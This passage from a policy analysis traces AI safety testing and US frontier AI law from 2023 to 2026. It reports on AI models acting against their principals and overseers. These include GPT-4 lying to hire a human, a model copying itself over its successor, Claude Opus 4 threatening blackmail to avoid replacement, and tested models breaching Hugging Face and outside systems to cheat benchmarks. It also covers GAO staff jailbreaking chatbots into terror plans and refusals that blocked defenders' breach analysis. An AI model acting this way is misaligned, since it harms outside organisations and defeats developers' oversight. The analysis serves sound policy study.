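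## Dangerous-capability tests and the first frontier AI laws

The tests of chatbots and of Grok ran alongside news about people those products had allegedly harmed. With tests for dangerous capabilities there are usually no such victims, because the tests are meant to find out whether a model could help cause a disaster before anyone uses it that way. An AI developer described such tests to the US Senate in July 2023. By the end of 2025, California and New York had enacted the first American laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

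### Anthropic's warning to the Senate

Some steps in making a biological weapon need specialist knowledge that people cannot find in textbooks or through Google. Anthropic spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI models could supply it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that models could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably" (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He extrapolated from the pace of progress and saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

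The first statement was a test result and the second was a forecast. Senators could not check either from the written testimony, which gave no scores and no comparison with people using only a search engine. Amodei offered them a private briefing and said that officials who had already been briefed found the results "disquieting". The secrecy was reasonable, since a full account might help an attacker. Senators of both parties expressed alarm, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

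Unlike many auditors, Amodei also proposed a remedy. New models would have to pass safety tests before release, and NIST, the measurement agency that had tested face recognition, would oversee the process. He conceded that the science of testing AI was at a very early stage and asked Congress to fund it.

Other tests from 2023 were more public but not much stronger. In an exercise at MIT, students got several chatbots past their safeguards within an hour and obtained advice relevant to causing a pandemic, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show how much the chatbots helped. At a Senate forum in December 2023, Rocco Casagrande (2023) reported that the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific had been running controlled experiments with developers since February.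 Alexander Titus, a biotechnology specialist, urged the senators to keep asking how much AI increases risk "compared to a baseline".

### Voluntary promises and an executive order

Four days before the hearing, seven companies including Anthropic had promised the White House that they would test their models before release, so Amodei's public testimony cannot have prompted those promises. The private briefings to officials might have, but Amodei described them in his testimony only as "recent" and did not say who attended.

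The executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 made part of the promise mandatory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government about very large training runs and hand over the results of their red-team tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a level no publicly known model had yet reached. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

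The lower threshold fits the biological warnings of 2023 well, as does the order's section on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, a measure the MIT exercise had recommended. But biosecurity specialists had asked for DNA screening for years before chatbots could give advice on biology, so its inclusion in the order is weak evidence of the exercise's influence.

The order reached level 4 on the outcome scale three months after the hearing and lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly and the next president can cancel it just as quickly. The order still scores 4, although it no longer requires anything.

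### The first uplift trials

In January 2024 two trials tried to measure uplift against control groups that had only the internet. RAND, an American research institute, gave teams of three up to seven weeks to plan a hypothetical biological attack. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between plans written with a chatbot and those written without one.

OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students and assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Graders marked their answers to planning questions out of 10. Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

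These results concern models that are now long out of date, and even at the time they were weaker evidence of safety than they looked. A trial with about 25 people in each arm has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of around 0.8 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. If scores had a standard deviation of two points, a real improvement of 0.88 points would have been statistically significant only about one time in three. The trials suggest that GPT-4 was unlikely to have a large effect, but they provide little evidence about whether it had a modest one.

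### Why the governor vetoed SB 1047

A few weeks after the trials came out, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training, rising to 30 per cent for repeat offences. For a model at the cost threshold, that meant $10 million and then $30 million.

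The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a rule based on model size could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where and how people used a model, and that no "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities supported it. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but did not mention the uplift trials.

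In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), the policy researcher Anton Leicht argued that advocates had tried to use the policy window too early. According to Leicht, warnings about biological risks had left some officials feeling more urgency than the evidence justified, and advocates who had relied on those warnings lost credibility when later studies suggested that the current risk was limited. They had also provoked an organised opposition that would be ready for the next bill. Leicht would have used the window to build government testing institutes and saved binding rules until the risks were more tangible. The argument depends on danger growing gradually, and Leicht accepts that it is less persuasive if capabilities jump without warning.

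The opposition did return in 2025, but the next bill passed anyway. It was much weaker than the one before it, so Leicht's account fits the bill's contents better than its passage.

### What the California report took from the tests

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to convene a working group on frontier models. The group finished in nine months. Unlike the sponsor of New York City's task force on algorithms, Wiener was still in office and had a pending bill that could include the group's recommendations.

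*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described the evidence on biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as unclear but growing. Much of the new evidence came from developers' ratings of their own models, which they publish in documents called system cards. The table adds two ratings that came after the report.

| Date | Developer | What it reported | In the California report? |
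|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Medium risk for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy | Yes |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | A "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards | Yes |
| Spring 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks | Yes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices with known biological threats | Yes |
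| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out the need | Yes |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent treated as High capability in biology, as a precaution | Too late |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High capability in cybersecurity | Too late |

Each company uses its own scale, so ratings cannot be compared across companies. They also do not show that a model has helped anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI raised their biological safeguards because they could no longer be confident that the risk was low.

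The working group also cited outside tests, including one in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. On loss of control, it cited experiments in which models schemed, appearing to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. It added that models can often detect evaluations, so a test might understate what a model would do in actual use.

The later uplift trials produced different results, mostly because they measured different things. In a trial that Anthropic reported with Claude Opus 4, people using the model scored about two and a half times as high on a written planning task as people who had only the internet. Active Site, a research organisation, tested practical skill in mid-2025 by having 153 novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks resembling steps in producing a virus. Few completed the main sequence, and those with chatbots were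 no more likely to do so than those without, although they did somewhat better on most individual steps. The results came out in February 2026, after California had legislated. Writing a better plan is evidently easier than carrying it out, but the models in the Active Site trial are more than a year old.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the first. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate.

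The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use, what they do when a model crosses one, and how they use outside assessors. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

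SB 53 specifies only the topics a framework must cover, and no test result obliges a company to hold a model back. Amodei had asked the Senate for tests that models must pass. The law instead requires companies to describe the tests they have chosen and to avoid false statements about them.

The evidence behind SB 53 is easier to trace through citations than the evidence behind San Francisco's face-recognition ordinance. In the law's findings, the legislature names the California report and states that the report and testimony at legislative hearings reflect advances in capability that could pose catastrophic risk. Developers had published test results in system cards, the report drew on those cards, and the legislature then drew on the report.

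Bommasani and colleagues recommended that policymakers consider marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. This is the report's main test, and it also appears in SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

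The governor's first objection to SB 1047, that it ignored smaller models, also applies to SB 53, the law he signed. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) pointed out that the threshold would not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In US government tests, those models had been far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American ones. The two bills differed most in how much they required of companies.

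| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | New York's RAISE Act (final version, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10 to 30% of training compute cost | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
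| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Legislators scaled back SB 53 in its final months before passage. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added a requirement for yearly independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. By September legislators had removed it to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and withheld risk assessments of internally used models from the public.

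### Where the deception clause came from

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must report it to an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident listed in the law involve harm that has already happened, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The fourth is a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the company's controls or monitoring.

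This fourth kind covers deception only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Suppose a company asks its model, during routine checks, whether a filter against weapons advice is working, and the model falsely says it is. The company would have to report the lie if it materially raised the risk of catastrophe, as in a similar example in the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. It would not have to report a lie told in a scenario it had built to tempt the model into lying. Incidents during testing in 2026 would make these cases harder to tell apart.

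The clause was in the 8 July 2025 version of SB 53, in which Wiener expanded a bill about whistleblowers and public computing into one about transparency. It did not come from SB 1047. An analysis that month by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) shows that the clause already had the exception for evaluations but not yet the requirement of increased catastrophic risk, which was added by September.

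The most likely source of the idea is the California report, published three weeks earlier. It warned that capable systems might develop deceptive behaviour, "including circumventing oversight mechanisms". SB 53 uses the words "circumventing oversight mechanisms" in its rules on internal use, which is close to conclusive evidence that those rules drew on the report. The incident clause expresses the same idea in different words, so the evidence that it came from the report is weaker.

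Test results lay behind the worry in the report. The committee's analysis lists several, and they all come from research settings:

- During testing, GPT-4 tried to hire a person online to solve a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites, and claimed to have a vision impairment.
- In a study of scheming, a model that was due for replacement copied its own code over its successor's.
- Models that were losing at chess sometimes tried to hack their opponent.
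- Claude Opus 4, in an invented scenario, threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced.

The Claude result appeared less than seven weeks before the July version of the bill. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio cited this kind of blackmail and cheating when he supported the amendments in a press release from Encode AI (2025), a campaign group that co-sponsored the bill. In its July analysis, the committee described the model as blackmailing the engineer. In September, it more carefully described the model as indicating "an intent to blackmail".

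The clause matches the tests, which is good evidence that safety evaluations shaped the law. But it excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, even though these produced most of the results that justified the clause. The exception is defensible, because without it companies would have a reason to stop looking for deception. It also means that the state learns least about the testing most likely to find the problem early.

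### New York and the federal government

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes the bill as requiring reasonable safeguards and barring companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, replacing much of the original with text from California's frontier AI law. The New York State Senate's version repeats California's statement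 that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final law dropped the whistleblower protections and the third-party audits in earlier drafts.

The final RAISE Act is stricter than SB 53 in a few ways, according to Davis Polk (2026). It creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, charges large developers for the office's running costs, and keeps the 72-hour deadline. It also includes California's deception clause, with the same two limits. California wrote that clause within weeks of a report, and it is now law in both states, though New York's version does not apply until 1 January 2027.

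Republicans in Congress had tried to prevent laws like these by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July 2025, about a week before Wiener's amendments. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December directing agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

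An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress would have to override the law or a court would have to strike it down, so the order is mainly a threat of lawsuits. It may still have influenced New York, where Hochul settled on a law close to California's the following week. Both states allow their agencies to accept federal incident reporting in place of state reporting if the federal rule is at least equivalent.

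Some developers preferred SB 53 to the alternatives. Anthropic endorsed it, while saying federal rules would be better, and contrasted its disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Americans for Responsible Innovation feared that Congress would adopt SB 53 as a national ceiling, because the law includes no power to set standards and could go out of date.

### How much evidence should come before a law

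Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, had already argued for the marginal-risk test in a 2024 paper on openly released models, written with Sayash Kapoor and others. They found that most studies of misuse had not compared AI with existing tools. Without that comparison, a government may restrict a model for giving out information already available in libraries, and lose the model's benefits without improving safety. The California report accepts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparison as evidence, so nobody has to wait for people to be harmed. It points out that the damage from a nuclear weapon can be predicted without seeing one explode. Where evidence is thin, it recommends rules that produce more of it, such as disclosure and incident reporting.

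In their 2025 paper *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued against requiring a high standard of proof before regulating AI. They pointed to tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which had delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research. They argued that the evidence about AI is also lopsided, because companies decide what to test and publish, and researchers study harms that are easy to measure before those that are not. They distinguished rules that limit what a company may do from rules that make it register, document and report. Rules of the second kind need little prior proof, since their purpose is to find out whether there is a problem.

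The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, and both could support most of SB 53. They differ more over rules like SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, and over who bears the burden of proof. A small trial that finds no significant uplift is a reason to do nothing if the government must demonstrate extra risk before acting. But it can be a reason to add safeguards if the developer must show that the risk is low, as Anthropic's policy required in May 2025.

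The record supports the marginal-risk side's argument for a baseline. In 2023 the public evidence was an alarming forecast and a classroom exercise without a control group, and the first controlled trials found small effects. If Leicht is right, advocates lost credibility by making the claim before the comparison had been done. By the summer of 2025 the forecast looked better. Amodei had predicted the risk would arrive in two to three years, and within two years both Anthropic and OpenAI were treating a model as potentially able to help a novice. But the laboratory trial is a reason to doubt that novices had yet gained the practical skill.

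A strict reading of the demonstrated-risk standard would have kept California from acting in September 2025, because no public trial had by then shown uplift in real laboratory work. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell are right that demonstrated risk is a demanding condition for acting. SB 53 came 26 months after Amodei's testimony, and in that time the only binding federal duty to report safety tests began and ended.

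Better evidence also did not lead to stronger rules in California. SB 1047 included audits and a release ban when public trials had found little evidence of danger. SB 53 ended up with neither, although developers had by then raised the risk ratings of their own models. Opponents' concerns led to the removal of the audit requirement from SB 53.

Developers only partly control the evidence about their models. They published ratings that made their own products look dangerous, and outsiders carried out some of the most influential tests, including the virology comparison and the study of scheming. But a company that chooses its own tests, thresholds and wording can choose less alarming ones, and without an audit neither state can easily tell. A marginal-risk approach needs trustworthy measurements as much as a precautionary one does, so those who want proof before regulation had at least as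 much reason to defend the audit clause as those who favor precaution.

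## Safety tests that became incidents

The tests that shaped SB 53 found dangers that had not yet reached anyone outside a laboratory. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Four months later, US government auditors published the results of covert tests in which four popular chatbots had helped them plan terrorist attacks. Of the two, only the breach caused harm, but members of Congress responded to both. Neither had produced a binding federal rule by early December.

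### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, without knowing who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous AI agent that spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer data.

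On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible for the intrusion. According to OpenAI (2026), it had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can attack software, on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test and had given them no direct internet access. The models got online anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and broke into its production database to take them and cheat on the test. They also used four accounts on four other online services.

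Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. But the breach fits Birkland's narrow definition of a focusing event far better than an audit does, because it was sudden, it had an identifiable victim, and officials and the public learned its cause on the same day.

The incident is weaker evidence about products on sale, because the models were running without the safeguards ordinary users encounter. It did show that hacking skill measured in tests can carry over to real systems. OpenAI itself drew that conclusion, citing earlier work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol sustained long, multi-step operations on practice networks.

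Headlines called the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagreed in an interview with Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In Deborah Stone's terms, the headlines told something close to an intentional story, with the machine as culprit, and Woodward told a mechanical one. The first story leads to a way to switch the machine off, and the second leads to rules about how its makers set it up and contain it.

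### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic began looking for similar cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, 2026). It reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of its hacking tests and disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had reached the systems of three outside organisations. One model got into a production database. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them (Xinhua, *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models*, 2026). Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data.

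Anthropic's incidents had a different cause from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm running the tests, had left a live connection. The models attacked real systems that they treated as part of the exercise. Several reports blurred the difference between the two companies' cases, and Alspach wrote that the models "managed to escape". Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case, also in a test built by Irregular, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

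On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a broader problem in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Models had acted on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, usually by getting round a restriction when they should have stopped. Fortune and The Business Times reported that in one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

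Both companies changed how they work, which is level 1 on the outcome scale. OpenAI adopted stricter controls on its infrastructure, even though they slowed its research somewhat, and asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models behaved. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking tests, along with some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In October it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

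OpenAI made its disclosure after Hugging Face had caught an intruder and told the public, and Anthropic's first disclosure depended on OpenAI's. If OpenAI's models had broken into an organization that didn't notice, as two of the three victims in Anthropic's incidents didn't, Anthropic might not have searched its transcripts that summer. Outsiders still know only what the companies found in their own searches.

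### Washington's responses, July to November

The table lists the main political responses to the incidents and what had followed by 5 December 2026.

| Date | Response | Outcome scale | Later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | "Kill switch" bill in the House | 3 | A sponsor was still promoting it in September; no sign of a vote |
| 9 September | OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory rules | Not a government response | The Speaker ruled out House action before the elections |
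| 15 September | Senators press for a vote on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 3 | No sign of a vote |
| 29 September | White House Accord | 1 | Six companies due to hire auditors by 31 December |
| 19 November | House AI safety caucus | Below 2 | Newly formed |

The House bill appeared two days after OpenAI's announcement. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In September, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, was promoting what appears to be the same bill, written with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) said it would require companies to build in a switch that a person can operate.

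OpenAI's request was more detailed. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting, monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and alignment tests that a model must pass before release. OpenAI also wanted developers to give prompt written notice when a model bypasses security controls. The URL of OpenAI's post contains the words "AI policy window", so its policy staff evidently knew Kingdon's term. Stanciuc cautions that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. These duties would cost a large developer proportionally less than a small one.

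Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a bill a year earlier, in September 2025, to create a federal programme that would assess and monitor advanced AI systems. In their letter to congressional leaders, they argued that hacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering innovation and signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the elections. President Trump dismissed talk of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

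Two weeks after that remark, on 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI and that the commitments are voluntary. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

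In the Accord, the companies promise the outside audits that California's legislature removed from SB 53. A weakness is that they will hire their auditors a month before anyone has to say what the auditors should check. The Accord is closest to level 1 on the outcome scale, since the companies have agreed to change their conduct without a law requiring it. Seven companies did much the same in 2023 when they promised the White House that they would test their models.

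The House caucus has the clearest link to the incidents. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the press release announcing the caucus cites both the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's disclosures as reasons for Congress to act. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, and Moran is one of its three chairs. The members plan to bring developers, outside experts and officials together to brief Congress after an AI security incident. A caucus is informal and cannot compel anyone to attend, so it is weaker than a hearing, but members can use it to work on bills between crises.

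### How well the remedies fit

A kill switch is useful only if someone knows that a model is doing harm. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity during the breach, so a well-placed switch might have shortened it. A switch would not have helped in Anthropic's first cases, which the company found by searching old transcripts.

The senators' bill would add government testing, but these incidents happened during testing, so a federal evaluator would have to contain the models better than two leading developers and a specialist firm did. The better argument for the bill is that a government tester, unlike a developer, would not be deciding whether to publish embarrassing results about its own product.

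OpenAI's proposed duty of written notice closely matches the July breach, which is fairly good evidence that the breach shaped the request. The close match also makes the duty too narrow. Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open by mistake, so on a strict reading they bypassed no control and the company would have had nothing to report. A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outsider's system would have covered both companies.

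### The auditors who posed as attackers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) normally audits federal programmes for Congress. Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, had asked it how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security or damage the economy. In spring 2026 GAO staff secretly tested the four most-used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO dated the report 16 October and released it on 18 November.

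GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios that investigators chose after talking to experts: a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. It tested each platform once and did not disclose which company's product produced which plan, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported.

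All four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours, each with a method and specific targets. Each platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators always got past the obstacle with what GAO calls common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews, including one with a bomb squad commander. They found that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets (Mascaro 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). GAO still judged the information from all four sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

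Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, all told GAO that their products had improved since the spring, and none denied that its safeguards could fail. Google stressed that the test had used earlier models, and SpaceXAI said it was working on safety with each release. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can extract harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify the findings. It also disputed the comparison between models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

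Hassan responded to the report immediately by announcing that one of her first hearings as chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee would be on AI risks. She is due to become chair in January, when Democrats take control. The hearing would be level 2. GAO has no authority over private companies, and its report has no recommendations section, so any remedy will have to come from Hassan's committee or its witnesses.

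### What a single run can show

One success proves that a platform's safeguards can fail, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they do. A platform tested once could fail that test even if its safeguards failed on only one attempt in 20. If all four platforms had the same chance of failing, four failures out of four would be unlikely unless that chance was at least 47 per cent, but nobody knows whether their chances were equal.

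Single runs are not enough to rank the platforms either. Two faced the bomb scenario and two faced the grid scenario, so differences between platforms given different scenarios might come from the task. This makes GAO's decision to hide the names easier to defend, but hiding them also removed the pressure that naming puts on a company.

In March, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that counted Grok's images, published an outside test with the opposite design. It put prompts from would-be attackers to ten named chatbots and reported how often each one helped. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association for security professionals, Perplexity helped in 100 per cent of responses and Meta AI in 97 per cent, while Claude discouraged the user in 76 per cent. Figures like these can be compared and tracked from one version to the next. But the group scored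 individual replies, whereas GAO went on to ask experts whether a whole plan would work.

One of the companies gave GAO a rough breakdown of more than 300 of its prompts. About a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third an attempt to steer the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directed the work, told an interviewer that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", since the investigators had got what they wanted anyway. The breakdown can be accurate and his criticism fair, because safeguards that worked 99 per cent of the time would still fail on about three of 300 prompts, which is enough for a patient attacker.

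GAO acknowledged that the information "wasn't new" and said the danger was how quickly the chatbots had combined it, in hours rather than the weeks or months the work might otherwise have taken. The greatest gap in the evidence is that GAO described no second team doing the same task with only a search engine, so the time saved is an estimate and the test does not measure uplift. This gap could matter in law. A company could argue that GAO's plans fall under SB 53's exception for publicly available information, and GAO could answer that a finished plan is different from its scattered parts.

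Stronger refusals, the obvious response to GAO's report, would also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone, including attackers, can download and run.

### Had the window already opened?

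Much of what happened after July had begun earlier. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill dated from 2025, and GAO had been working on its audit since December of that year. In March 2026, August Pfluger, a Republican who chairs a House subcommittee, asked GAO in a letter to review terrorists' use of AI (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). That spring, officials showed members of the House Homeland Security Committee models with their safeguards removed, and the models answered questions about making a nuclear bomb. By early June, a House subcommittee had held a hearing on AI security. The transcript published by Tech Policy Press includes a warning about models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than human experts.

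The speaker at that hearing imagined such a model in the hands of a Chinese state hacker. About six weeks later, it was an American company's own test in which a model found the flaws. The breach therefore changed how the problem was defined more than its place on the agenda. Until then, most of these discussions had focused on danger from foreign states, terrorists and tampered models. Afterwards, legislators also had to consider what leading American developers do before release.

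Other events in the same months make it hard to credit the breach with the rest. Solender traced the burst of bipartisan proposals in September to current and former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, who had gone public that month with fears about their own products. On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published in the AI policy publication Transformer, AI had decided few races, but strong legislation had become much more likely.

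Criminal use of AI added to the pressure for regulation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure since at least October. Rules for developers' test environments would not stop these attacks, which came from people misusing AI. Politicians nonetheless treat misuse and test incidents together. The caucus's founding document warns that AI tools have greatly reduced the skill needed for an attack.

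The incidents probably widened a policy window that was already open. They gave supporters of a year-old bill a new argument, brought some Republicans into a safety caucus, and probably led to OpenAI's notice clause. The kill-switch bill is the development most likely to have been caused directly by the breach, though it appeared within two days and may well have already existed in draft. The main obstacle was political. Until January the House Speaker opposed quick action, and even after the change of majority a bill will need the signature of a president who has called the danger a hoax.

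### What was binding by December

Neither the incidents nor GAO's tests had led to a federal statute by 5 December 2026. The pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Accord is voluntary. The executive order Trump signed the same day binds federal agencies, but the instruction Arnold & Porter highlighted was to call AI "super intelligence".

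California's new laws have a weak connection to the breach. In September, OpenAI backed four of the state's bills, covering independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and children's use of chatbots. Newsom signed two of them the day before OpenAI published its request. The state's deadline for introducing bills is in February, so all four were probably introduced before July, although legislators may have amended them over the summer.

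Older laws did not cover the breach well. California already required reports of critical safety incidents, but nobody had been injured, and the only category that does not require harm concerns models that deceive their developer. Federal computer-crime law punishes people who intentionally break into a system. Hugging Face reported a break-in, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a person chose the target.

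## Designing safety evaluations that can trigger legal duties

In 2026, GAO investigators got attack plans from four chatbots, and no federal law required the companies to do anything about it. Congress had never defined what counts as failing such a test or what a company must do when its product fails. Legislators can attach a duty to some tests much more easily than to others, mostly because of choices the evaluator makes before the first run.

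### From a claim to a duty

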